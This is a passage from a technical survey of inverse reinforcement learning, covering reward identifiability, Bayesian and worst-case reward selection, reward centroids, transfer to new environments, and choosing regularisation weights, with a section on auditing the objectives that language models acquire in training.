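The same holds for a continuous prior. With independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation 1 on the three entries, their average has a standard deviation of 0.58, and no amount of data changes this. The entries of the most probable cost under this prior sum to zero only because the prior is centred on zero.

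With several states, potential shaping has the same effect, because it adds a function of the state to Q* and so changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for a softmax expert there is no further ambiguity when the cost depends only on the state and action. If disliking waiting and disliking the corridor predict the same behaviour, someone who initially thinks the robot is three times as likely to dislike waiting will still think so after watching it for a year.

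*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its posterior concentrates on a class of equivalent rewards as data accumulate, rather than on the true reward. Some methods pick one member of the class by convention. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for instance, sets the reward of one reference state to zero, which removes an arbitrary constant without affecting behaviour in any of the tasks it considers. Such a convention makes the answer unique but provides no evidence that the chosen reward is the true one.

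### Gaussian processes

If the prior treats each state's cost as independent, learning that one stretch of road has a high cost gives no direct information about the next. Ramachandran and Amir linked neighbouring states using a prior from physics, the Ising model, in adventure games where an agent collects treasure and avoids guards. This prior gave more accurate estimates of the rewards than independent priors did.

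Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, linked states through their features instead. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel gives the covariance between the costs of two states with features x and x′:

k(x,x′) = v · exp(−½ Σₖ wₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²).

The number v sets how widely costs vary, and each weight wₖ sets how quickly the cost can change with feature k. If wₖ = 1, the costs of two states that differ only in feature k have a correlation of 0.61 when the difference is 1, and 0.01 when it is 3. Small weights therefore make the cost smooth. If wₖ = 0, states that differ only in feature k must have the same cost.

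Levine and colleagues learn the weights along with the costs u at a chosen set of points, usually the states in the demonstrations. They maximise the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under maximum-entropy IRL plus

−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(v,w),

where K is the matrix of covariances between the points. The term in u penalises costs that vary more than the kernel leads one to expect, and the determinant term penalises complex kernels. Interpolation gives the costs of all other states. A linear cost can only add up the effects of features, but this one can represent combinations, such as speed being bad only near a police car.

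Without safeguards, this objective would bring back the trivial solution. As the weights approach zero, all points become perfectly correlated, |K| approaches zero and −½ log|K| grows without limit. In ordinary regression, the observed outputs prevent this. In IRL the costs are unknown too, so the optimiser can make them all equal and shrink every feature's weight towards zero. Levine and colleagues avoid this by treating the positions of the points as slightly uncertain and using a prior P(v,w) that penalises near-perfect correlations.

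In a simulated highway test, human demonstrators drove fast but slowed down near police cars. The method recovered a cost that penalised speeding near the police, a relationship that two earlier methods did not capture accurately. In grids with coloured objects, adding irrelevant colours also harmed the method's performance less than that of the earlier methods.

### Why a flat prior is not neutral

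Someone who knows nothing about the expert's cost might give equal probability to every cost with entries between −1 and 1. In the three-action example, this prior makes each action equally likely to be the best, but in general it favours some policies over others, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

Their Proposition 3.1 uses two states, which we can picture as a corridor and a room. In the corridor, a robot can wait or enter the room. Once in the room, it stays there forever and can sit or stand. The robot has four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would make each optimal with probability ¼. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run costs of waiting, sitting and standing matter. Waiting is best if its cost is the lowest of the three, which has probability ⅓ because the three costs are independent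 and have the same distribution. Entering the room is therefore best with probability ⅔.

| Policy | Probability of being optimal |
|---|---|
| Wait, and sit if in the room | 1/6 |
| Wait, and stand if in the room | 1/6 |
| Enter and sit | 1/3 |
| Enter and stand | 1/3 |

Lazzati and Metelli calculate that the first row has a volume of 8/3 out of 16, whereas a neutral volume would be 4. The bias grows with the number of things to do in the room. With ten activities there, the probability that waiting is best is 1/11, so a modeller who splits "sit" into several kinds of sitting changes the prior belief about whether the robot will enter.

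Proposition 3.2 covers experts that behave randomly. Suppose there is one state with two actions, costs lie between −1 and 1, and the temperature is 1. If the expert takes each action half the time, the two actions must have equal costs, and the cost of action 2 can lie anywhere in an interval of length 2. If the expert takes action 1 a third of the time, action 1 must cost log 2 = 0.69 more than action 2, which leaves an interval of length 1.31. The flat prior therefore gives more weight to experts whose choices are close to uniformly random. It also rules out any expert that takes one action more than 88% of the time, because the two costs can differ by at most 2.

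Whether this bias is a defect depends on what the prior represents. If costs are in fact independent and uniform, places with more options are more often worth entering, so the bias is correct. Lazzati and Metelli consider a learner that does not know how costs are distributed, and construct replacement priors that give policies equal weight. They also prove that, if the expert is optimal, the flat prior favours no deterministic policy on average over uniformly random transition laws. But a learner usually faces one known environment, where the bias remains.

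### Posteriors for larger problems

PolicyWalk repeatedly solves planning problems as it moves from one cost to another. Later methods avoid this by putting the distribution on Q* and computing the cost from Q* in one step, much as IQ-Learn does.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the posterior over the optimal action values, Q*, with a Gaussian whose means and covariances come from a neural network. The covariances are essential because each action's value can be very uncertain even when the differences between actions' values are well known. This happens because the demonstrations give no information about a shift that changes the values of all actions in a state equally.

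The experiments compared the method, QVIRL, with two others on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, using five demonstrations of five steps each. ValueWalk is a slower sampling method. AVRIL is an earlier approximation that keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of Q*. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward in 90% of states. The policy score is 0 for random behaviour and 100 for optimal behaviour.

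| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Score of policy from mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, so a method can return a distribution and still be overconfident. The rewards in these grids came from a Gaussian distribution and the expert followed the softmax rule, so the test does not cover cases where either assumption is wrong. Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on two Atari games from raw pixels, which they describe as a first for Bayesian IRL. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, which returns no distribution.

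A Bayesian learner can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. *MAVRL* (2026) does this with several types of human feedback, and a designer's stated cost can serve as evidence in the same way.

### Inferring the objectives of language models

Developers train language models with rewards, but it is hard to tell what objective a trained model has acquired. Some researchers therefore treat the model as the expert and its outputs as demonstrations. Several recent methods return a single reward. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a softmax rule to an agent's actions by maximum likelihood and treats the value of each state as a linear function of the model's internal activations. *IR³* (2026) compares a trained model's responses with those of baseline models. Its reconstructed rewards correlated with the actual ones at 0.89 or higher.

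Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, inferred a posterior over costs instead. They trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model with one from the original. The candidate cost is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero for every weight. They modelled the probability that the trained model's completion is preferred as a logistic function of the difference in cost between the two completions. They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

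For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the recovered cost was lower for the trained model's completion in 75% of pairs. It was higher for a toxic text than for a non-toxic one 83% of the time, and 92% of the time for a related model with eight billion parameters. On a separate helpfulness task, accuracy on pairs was about 73% for both models.

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior covariance. It fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five, which they describe as effectively eliminating non-identifiability. These values are evidence that ambiguity fell, but not that it was nearly eliminated. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so if each has one weight, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell only from 0.95 to 0.80. The log-determinant reached −1,285 for the larger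 model, but that model has twice as many weights, and their typical standard deviation was 0.85. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so splitting the data cannot in itself reduce ambiguity.

The posterior helped identify unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the altered cases from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's own output scored below 0.6. Part of this success does not depend on what the model learned, because the variance of a linear reward tends to grow as a text's features move away from the average, even before training.

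Finally, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model on the mean of the inferred reward. With the mean from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxicity by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the means from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true classifier. They attribute the improvement to a narrower posterior. But the retraining used only the mean, so the improvement must have come from a better mean rather than directly from the narrower posterior.

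## Choosing a cost for use in a different environment

In the environment where the expert acted, a learner can often plan well with any cost that fits. If the expert's policy is optimal under the true cost and is the only optimal policy under the recovered cost, planning with the recovered cost reproduces it. The choice among costs matters more once the transitions, the available actions or the constraints change, because costs that share an optimal policy in one environment can have different optimal policies in another.

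### Which ambiguities are harmless

Skalse and colleagues' general test is that observations are sufficient for a given use if any two costs that predict the same observations also give the same result in that use. For example, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 10, 10) predict the same behaviour from an optimal expert. A learner can use either to find an optimal policy, but has to choose between them to know how much a mistake costs.

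The table applies this test to four ways of changing a cost while holding the environment, the starting distribution and the softmax temperature fixed. The first two columns of results follow from the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, and the third follows because total cost is linear in c.

| Change to the cost | Finding an optimal policy | Predicting a softmax expert | Measuring how much better one policy is than another |
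|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant or a shaping term | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Multiplying by a positive number other than 1 | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Resizing the gaps of suboptimal actions but keeping them above zero | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Reducing one of these gaps to zero | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

The last row shows why a projected cost such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) can mislead a planner even when the environment has not changed.

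Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment. One exception is error-free rankings of paths, which give the order of the costs but not the size of the differences. Three paths would be ranked the same way whether they cost 0, 2 and 3 or 0, 2 and 10, but an even gamble between the first and last has a lower expected cost than the middle path only in the first case.

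### Removing the expert's action

Suppose the expert in the three-action example always takes action 1, and the learner must act in an environment where action 1 is unavailable. Under the cost (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), the learner chooses action 2. Under (0, 1, 1), it is indifferent between actions 2 and 3, and under (0, 1, 0.5), which fits equally well, it chooses action 3. The demonstrations show only that no action has a lower cost than action 1, so they give no information about which of the other two is better.

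The choice between actions 2 and 3 therefore depends on the selection rule. A learner that uses the projection of ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) takes action 2 because its prior cost is 0.3 lower than that of action 3. Ng and Russell's margin rule with a small penalty returns (−1, 1, 1), which gives the two actions equal cost. The same problem arises if action 1 remains available but a constraint limits its use to half the time.

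Other data could settle the question. If the expert seeks entropy with λ = 1 and takes the three actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), action 2 costs 0.41 less than action 3. Watching an optimal expert without action 1 available would also show which of the two it prefers. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity whenever each rules out some costs that the other allows, and suggest collecting data from several environments.

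Potential shaping remains harmless when an action is removed. The remaining actions keep their transitions, so shaping still shifts every remaining policy's total cost by the same amount.

### Changing the transitions

Shaping can become harmful when the transitions change. Suppose a fault swaps the robot's controls in the corridor, so that "wait" takes it to the dock and "walk" leaves it where it is. The table shows the best plan under each of four costs. All four fit an entropy-seeking expert that walked 90% of the time in the original corridor, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

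| Cost of (waiting, walking, dock) | Interpretation | Best plan with swapped controls |
|---|---|---|
| (2.29, 0, 0) | Waiting is unpleasant | Choose "walk" forever |
| (0, −22.9, 0) | Reaching the dock earns a prize | Choose "walk" forever |
| (0, 0, −2.55) | Being at the dock is pleasant | Choose "wait" and go to the dock |
| (2.55, 2.55, 0) | Being in the corridor is unpleasant | Choose "wait" and go to the dock |

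The second cost gives the prize for the action that used to reach the dock, so after the swap the robot collects the prize at every step without reaching the dock. A learner restricted to costs that depend only on the state would send the robot to the dock.

The ambiguity is even greater if the cost can also depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Costs of 0 for both rooms fit the same behaviour as costs of 50 for reaching A and −50 for reaching B, because both pairs average 0. If the probability of reaching A rises to 51%, the second average becomes 1 while the first stays at 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change, then for any number, some cost that fits the original behaviour has that number as its average under the new probabilities.

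Limiting the size of the costs would exclude the most extreme cases. Costs of the form c(s,a) avoid this ambiguity, but they assume that an action's cost does not depend on the state it leads to. If it does, c(s,a) is an average over outcomes in the old environment, and it may be wrong in the new one even if the learner recovered it exactly.

### Any cost, the worst cost or the average cost

In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli sort methods for acting in a new environment into three main groups. They judge a policy by how much its cost in that environment exceeds that of the best permitted policy.

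"Best-case" methods choose any feasible cost and plan with it. They are guaranteed to succeed only if the chosen cost leads to the same plan as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli count the original maximum-entropy method, Guided Cost Learning and Choi and Kim's method of choosing the most probable cost as best-case. They treat margin rules as a separate but closely related group of heuristics. The label seems to fit projection onto a well-informed prior cost less well, because the choice is then not arbitrary.

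Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest excess cost over the feasible set is smallest. They need a limit on the costs. The costs (0, k, 0) and (0, 0, k) are feasible for every positive k, so if action 1 is missing, every policy has an unlimited worst-case excess cost and all policies tie. If costs must lie between 0 and 1, the chosen policy takes actions 2 and 3 equally often, which keeps the excess cost to at most 0.5. Always taking one of them could lead to an excess cost of 1.

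"On-average" methods assign a weight to each feasible cost and minimise the weighted average of the excess cost. This is equivalent to planning with the average cost, by the same argument Ramachandran and Amir gave for using the posterior mean. Lazzati and Metelli show that this also holds with new transitions and constraints, because the lowest achievable total cost does not depend on which policy the learner picks.

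### Priors that treat policies equally

Because a flat prior over cost entries favours some policies, Lazzati and Metelli construct a different prior. For an optimal expert, they define it through the gaps g and potentials Φ that make up every feasible cost. They draw each gap uniformly between zero and a limit, and each value of Φ uniformly from a range centred on zero. They also adjust the range of Φ for each policy, because converting potentials into costs stretches some sets of potentials more than others.

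Suppose a robot can wait in a corridor or enter a room that it can never leave, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The same range of potentials Φ produces ten times the volume of costs for a policy that enters the room as for one that waits. Lazzati and Metelli therefore make the range for each of the two potentials 3.2 times as wide for the waiting policy, which gives the two policies equal weight.

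The average cost, or centroid, has a simple formula. The potentials average to zero, and the gaps of all the actions the expert avoids have the same mean. After rescaling, the centroid for an expert that takes one action per state is:

- 0 for the expert's action in a visited state;
- 1 for any other action in a visited state;
- 1 − 1/A for every action in an unvisited state, where A is the number of actions.

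As rewards, these values are 1, 0 and 1/A. In an unvisited state, each action is equally likely to be the best one under the prior, so all actions have the same average reward.

Lazzati and Metelli also derive centroids for experts that act randomly, assuming that these experts visit every state. For an entropy-seeking expert, the centroid is −log π(a|s). Fu and colleagues had considered this cost and rejected it for use in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, but argue that the centroid minimises the average excess cost when no further assumptions are available.

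For a softmax expert, the centroid is log(maxₐ′ π(a′|s)) − log π(a|s), so the expert's most probable action always has zero cost. When the expert is undecided, for example choosing uniformly among five actions, the softmax centroid assigns every action zero cost, while the entropy-based centroid assigns each a cost of 1.61, which gives the learner a reason to avoid that state.

Estimating these centroids requires only demonstrations, not knowledge of the transition law. Suppose an expert always takes the same action in a given state and visits 100 states, each with at least a 10% chance of appearing in any recording. If the recordings are long enough, 77 of them suffice to find the centroid exactly with probability 95%. For experts who randomise, rare actions make estimation harder. Lazzati and Metelli state that the required number of recordings is inversely proportional to the probability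 of the rarest action, but the lemmas they combine make it inversely proportional to the square of that probability.

### Replaying the expert's actions

If the expert takes one action per state and visits every state, the centroid assigns cost 0 to the expert's actions and 1 to all others. Repeating the expert's actions then has zero total cost, and no policy can do better, whatever the transitions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a planner using this centroid therefore copies the expert in any new environment without constraints. The same holds for a softmax expert's most probable actions. In the corridor with swapped controls, the robot keeps choosing "walk" and never reaches the dock.

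Simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, illustrate this. The new environment reverses the directions, so that "left" moves the agent right. In one simulation, the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. Planning with the centroid gives a policy that largely repeats the expert's actions, even though those actions now have the opposite effect.

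The centroid policy resembles one that Lazzati and Metelli compute by matching the expert's occupancy measure as closely as possible in the new environment. The main difference is that the matching policy favours the states the expert visited most, while the centroid policy treats all visited states alike. When the agent starts outside the visited region, both policies return to it, but under the centroid policy any visited state is good enough. When an obstacle separates the agent from part of the region, the matching policy goes around it at γ = 0.9, while the centroid policy for an entropy-seeking expert stays in the nearer part. At γ = 0.99, that centroid policy also goes around the obstacle.

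The centroid policies therefore do not simply copy the expert's policy. Copying the expert where it acted and choosing actions at random elsewhere produced largely meaningless behaviour and could violate constraints. Planning with a randomly chosen feasible cost produced behaviour with little relation to the expert's.

The return to visited states depends partly on the cost chosen for actions in unvisited states. For experts that act randomly, the simulations raised any probability below one in a million to that value, so every action in an unvisited state cost about 14. For an expert with one action per state, the five-action formula gives actions in unvisited states a cost of only 0.8, less than the cost of departing from the expert in a visited state.

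Lazzati and Metelli do not score the policies against a true cost, so their simulations show how the policies behave but not how well they perform. Replaying the expert's actions makes sense if the actions themselves matter, as when an expert follows a required procedure, but not if the expert chose them for their results.

The resemblance to imitation comes from both the prior and the averaging. The potentials Φ describe how good it is to be in each state, and the prior gives equal weight to Φ and −Φ. Any attraction to the dock is therefore cancelled by an equal aversion to it, and only the gaps between actions remain.

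A flat prior on the cost entries can lead to the opposite plan. Suppose an optimal robot always walks to its dock in the original corridor, with γ = 0.9 and costs between −1 and 1. Averaging over the feasible costs gives 0.36 for waiting, −0.03 for walking and −0.30 for the dock. With swapped controls, choosing "wait" once and staying at the dock has a discounted average cost of −0.23 per step, compared with −0.03 for choosing "walk" forever. The robot therefore goes to the dock under the flat prior but stays in the corridor under the prior that treats policies equally, although neither prior contains specific knowledge about docks.

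Weights that are equal in the original environment may also be unequal in the new one. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, two actions both keep an agent in its current state in the original environment, but in the new one the second action moves it permanently to another state. With γ close to 1 and one choice of limits, their prior makes staying best with probability ⅓ and leaving best with probability ⅔, whereas a flat prior would give each ½. They describe their prior as a mathematical tool for making a decision and do not claim that experts' costs follow it.

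### Rob-ReL and the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue for the worst-case approach. For any decision whose loss depends on the true cost, they select the option whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. This worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the decision. Many imitation algorithms already follow the same rule in the original environment, including those that minimise the apprentice's largest excess cost over a class of cost functions.

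A numerical measure is more useful than the all-or-nothing test of Skalse and colleagues when the feasible costs nearly agree. Suppose the only feasible costs are (0, 1, 1) and (0.1, 0, 1). They have different optimal actions, so the data fail the test, but always taking action 1 costs at most 0.1 more than necessary. The policy with the lowest worst-case excess cost takes action 1 about 91% of the time and action 2 otherwise, which limits the excess to 0.091. Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the two actions equally in such cases, but this would raise the excess cost under (0, 1, 1) to 0.5.

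The safest cost to give a planner may not fit the data. If the candidate costs for actions 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0.5), always taking action 3 costs 0.5 more than necessary under either candidate, while always taking action 1 or always taking action 2 could cost 1 more. Action 3 is therefore the safest choice, but neither candidate nor any weighted average of them makes it the only optimal action, so the planner needs a different cost.

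Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves a narrower problem than planning. It estimates how much the total costs of two given policies differ in a particular environment. Rob-ReL accepts demonstrations from experts whose excess cost stays below a declared limit, rankings of pairs of paths, and rankings of pairs of policies. For example, someone could watch recordings of two drivers and state which one drives better. The algorithm works as follows:

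1. Estimate from recordings how often each policy takes each action in each state.
2. Explore the environments in which the experts gave demonstrations, to learn the transitions needed to check that they were nearly optimal.
3. Find the lowest and highest differences in total cost, m and M, that any feasible cost allows. Both searches are convex problems, and Rob-ReL solves them by alternately adjusting the cost and the penalties for violating the constraints.
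4. Return the midpoint (m + M)/2 and the largest possible error, (M − m)/2.

Suppose the learner wants to compare actions 2 and 3 after seeing an expert that always takes action 1. With costs between 0 and 1, the difference c₂ − c₃ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the estimate is 0, with an error of up to 1. Adding the assumption that action 2 is at least as good as action 3 narrows the range to between −1 and 0, so the estimate becomes −0.5, with an error of up to 0.5.

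Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the estimate's error exceeds the smallest possible worst-case error by at most ε. The reported error bound is also accurate to within ε. The number of recordings needed grows as 1/ε² and polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and the length of the task. The proof assumes that the true cost is in the feasible set and that some cost satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The second assumption fails if any expert is declared exactly optimal, because an expert's excess cost cannot be negative, so each expert must have a positive allowance for error.

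One demonstration of the Rob-ReL algorithm uses a simulated road with three lanes, where a person named Alice values driving over a ball, a square and a triangle at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39 in favour of steering right. Given six pieces of feedback and exact knowledge of the policies and transitions, Rob-ReL bounded the difference between −0.62 and 1.02. It returned an estimate of 0.2, with an error of up to 0.82.

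The estimate was off by 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. An arbitrary feasible cost could have given an error of up to 1.64. Rob-ReL halves this maximum by choosing the midpoint of the range. Narrowing the range would require more feedback.

### The price of caution

In their centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli object that worst-case policies can be too conservative and hard to compute, and that the limit on costs introduces its own bias. In their paper on robustness, they defend the worst-case rule by arguing that they know only which costs are feasible, not how probable each one is. Rob-ReL avoids the computational difficulty because it estimates a single difference instead of searching for a policy.

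A small example shows the drawback of caution. Suppose a machine carries out the learner's requests. A request for action 1 produces action 1 with probability 0.4 and action 2 with probability 0.6. A request for action 3 always produces action 3, and the learner cannot request action 2. The feasible costs lie between 0 and 1, with c₁ the lowest, and the averages below weight them equally.

| Selection rule | Share of requests for action 1 | Average excess cost | Largest excess cost |
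|---|---|---|---|
| Any feasible cost, such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) | 100% | 0.045 | 0.6 |
| Any feasible cost, such as (0, 1, 0.5) | 0% | 0.195 | 1 |
| Average cost | 100% | 0.045 | 0.6 |
| Worst-case | 62.5% | 0.101 | 0.375 |

Choosing any feasible cost can work as well as averaging, but the result depends on which cost the method happens to return. The worst-case rule reduces the largest excess cost from 0.6 to 0.375, but more than doubles the average excess cost. This may be reasonable for a single decision with serious consequences, but it is harder to justify for many small decisions about different experts, where the average matters more.

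The worst-case rule also depends on prior assumptions. If the limit on c₃ rises from 1 to 2, the share of requests for action 1 rises from 62.5% to 77%, although the expert's behaviour is the same. When action 1 is missing entirely and costs lie between 0 and 1, every division of time between actions 2 and 3 has the same average excess cost, 0.125. Dividing the time equally minimises the largest excess cost, so in this case following the worst-case rule does not raise the average.

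## How much weight to give the prior, and what happens when it is wrong

Demonstrations can correct some errors in a prior cost ĉ, but the regularisation weight α limits how far they can move the recovered cost. Junca and Leiva tested their relaxed projection method on two simulated problems, stocking a shop and crossing a grid.

### A shop with a misleading expert

The shop holds up to 15 units. In each period the manager sees the stock s and orders a more units, which arrive at once. Customers then ask for a random number of units, ten on average, and the shop loses any sale it cannot fill. The cost is

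c_o · a + c_h · (s + a) − c_s · (expected number of units sold),

so three parameters, for ordering, holding and selling, determine all 136 entries of the cost function. The discount factor is 0.9. The true parameters are (3, 0.5, 15), and the optimal policy restocks to 14 units.

The expert acts optimally for the cost parameters (5, 8, 15). It greatly overestimates the cost of holding stock and therefore keeps too little. The prior cost uses (4, 2, 14). With α = 0.1, Junca and Leiva ran their algorithm 1,000 times from random starting points and averaged the results. Fitting the three parameters to the learned cost by least squares gave (3.4, 2.3, 14.1). The apprentice policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units.

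The method produced a good policy but did not recover the true cost. Its estimate of the holding cost ended at 2.3, further from the true value of 0.5 than the prior's value of 2. The other two parameters moved closer to their true values, but the straight-line distance between all three estimates and the true parameters fell only from 2.06 to 2.05.

A short calculation shows how much this matters for planning. An extra unit costs c_o + c_h to order and hold. If it sells, it brings in c_s, and if not, it saves an order in the next period, worth 0.9c_o. It is therefore worth stocking if its chance of selling exceeds

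(0.1c_o + c_h) / (c_s − 0.9c_o).

The table applies this rule, assuming that demand never exceeds the shop's capacity.

| Parameters | (c_o, c_h, c_s) | Chance of sale needed | Best restocking level |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 0.5, 15) | 6.5% | 14 |
| Prior | (4, 2, 14) | 23% | 12 |
| Expert's | (5, 8, 15) | 81% | 7 |
| Recovered | (3.4, 2.3, 14.1) | 24% | 12 |

A planner given the recovered parameters would do no better than one given the prior. The apprentice keeps more stock than either the expert or a planner using the prior would, so its policy is not a compromise between them. Either of two things could explain the difference. The policy comes from the algorithm's averaged estimate of μ, which need not be optimal for the learned cost after a limited number of steps. The least-squares fit drops any part of the learned cost that three parameters cannot express.

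### Changing the prior and the weight

A second test kept α at 0.1, used an optimal expert and made the prior by adding random errors to the true parameters. The largest possible error rose from 0% to 100% of each parameter in 100 steps, with five random draws at each step. The learned cost moved further from the true one as the errors grew. The method tracked the selling price, the largest parameter, most closely. Even a 100% error puts the prior's holding cost between 0 and 1, so this test does not cover an error as large as the first experiment's, where the prior's holding cost was four times the true value.

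To study α, Junca and Leiva reused the misleading expert, took the true cost as the prior, and varied α from 0 to 0.5. The learned cost approached the true cost as α rose, as it was bound to, because a larger α pulls the answer towards the prior. The test shows that a correct prior can make up for a poor expert, but not how far to trust a prior that may be wrong.

The apprentice had a lower true cost than the expert at every weight α tested, and its performance hardly changed with α. The weights included α = 0, where the prior has no influence and an exact solution would copy the expert. Any improvement there must come from the approximate algorithm, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement at other weights is due to the prior.

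Another comparison, also with α set to 0, tested a search over all costs with entries between −1 and 1 against a search over only weighted averages of the ordering, holding and selling features. The restricted search settled faster. The two searches gave similar policies in small shops, but the unrestricted search did better as capacity grew. Junca and Leiva suggest that the restricted search was too rigid to adapt to sampling errors.

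| Test | Expert | Prior cost | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, single setting | Optimal for (5, 8, 15) | (4, 2, 14) | 0.1 |
| Shop, errors in the prior | Optimal | True cost plus errors of up to 100% | 0.1 |
| Shop, varying weight | Optimal for (5, 8, 15) | True cost | 0 to 0.5 |
| Shop, restricted search | Optimal | None | 0 |
| Grid | Suboptimal | Half the obstacles and goals | 0 to 0.1 |

### A grid with half the obstacles marked

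The grid is the only test that varies α with an imperfect prior. Obstacles cost 1, goals cost −1 and all other cells cost 0. Wind disturbs 20% of moves, and the discount factor is 0.7. Junca and Leiva made a suboptimal expert by stopping a linear-programming solver early. Their prior gave the correct costs to a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the goals, and zero to every other cell.

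As α increased, maps of the learned cost had more cells near zero and showed the main obstacles more clearly. When α was too large, the method erased the costs of obstacles that were missing from the prior and rarely covered in the demonstrations. This happens because the recovered cost is ĉ + (μ − μ_E)/(2α), so the correction to the prior ĉ shrinks as α grows. If the prior gives an obstacle zero cost and the apprentice spends 0.001 more of its discounted time there than the expert does, the correction is 0.5 at α = 0.001 but only 0.005 at α = 0.1.

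At α = 0.001 and α = 0.005, the apprentice policy closely resembled the one learned with no prior, although the cost looked more like the true one. Judging the weight by the policy alone would therefore have missed the improvement. The prior in this test left out some obstacles but never put one in an empty cell.

### Choosing the weight from data

Junca and Leiva leave the choice of α as an open problem, and it is a standard problem in other fields that use regularisation. *Statistical inverse learning problems with random observations* (2023) explains that the best weight depends on unknown properties of the true solution, such as its smoothness, so statisticians generally cannot fix it in advance and instead use the data to choose it.

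One way to choose α is to hold back some demonstrations. The learner fits a cost and policy for each candidate α on most of the data, then keeps the α whose policy best predicts the rest. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this method to choose a discount factor, with 80% of the expert's state-action pairs for fitting and 20% for validation. On four tasks, the chosen discount factors gave policies close to those from the best choice available with all the data, and better than those from the true discount factor, 0.99.

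The discrepancy principle instead sets the weight using an estimate of the noise. *Data completion and stochastic algorithms for PDE inversion problems with many measurements* (2013) adjusts the weight until the misfit equals the known noise level, because a closer fit would reproduce the noise. The corresponding rule in IRL would pick the largest α that keeps the expert's excess cost within a declared limit. For an expert that always takes action 1 and ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), a limit of 0.1 gives α = 3.3 and a cost of (0.45, 0.35, 0.5). A limit of 0.4 allows any α, so the learner can return ĉ without using the demonstrations.

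The limit is hard to set. Engineers can often measure the noise in an instrument, but an expert's excess cost depends on the true cost, which the learner is trying to find. *Regula falsi based automatic regularization method for PDE constrained optimization* (2018) describes an alternative that needs no noise estimate, the L-curve, which plots the misfit against the regularisation term for many weights. The curve often has a rough L shape, and the user picks the weight at the corner. Junca and Leiva calculated both quantities over a range of α but did not use them to choose a weight. The curve may have no corner. In the three-action example, plotting the expert's excess cost against the distance from ĉ gives a straight line.

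### Structural risk minimisation

Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, choose between whole classes of rewards. A small class may leave out the true reward, while a large one may fit accidents in the data. Their method has three steps:

1. For each class, find the reward that makes the expert look most nearly optimal. The measure is the gradient of the expert's total reward with respect to the parameters of its policy, which is zero if no small change to the policy would help.
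2. Add a penalty for the complexity of the class. This is an upper bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M demonstrations.
3. Choose the class with the lowest total.

Qu and colleagues require the feature weights to be non-negative and sum to one, because a zero reward would make every gradient zero. They tested the method on a control problem whose true reward was quadratic in the state and the action, using 1,000 trajectories and five nested classes of polynomials. The misfit fell until the third class, the smallest to contain the true reward, and then changed little. The penalty kept rising, so their sum was, on average, lowest for the third class. In 50 repetitions, the method occasionally chose one of the two simpler classes.

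This procedure selects a class rather than α, but it could be adapted by letting each class contain all costs within some distance r of ĉ. A small r has the same effect as a large α. With few demonstrations, the penalty would favour staying close to the prior, and with more it would allow larger corrections. The adapted procedure would still assume that the expert is close to optimal, so it would treat the expert's systematic mistakes as evidence about the cost.

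### What held-out behaviour cannot show

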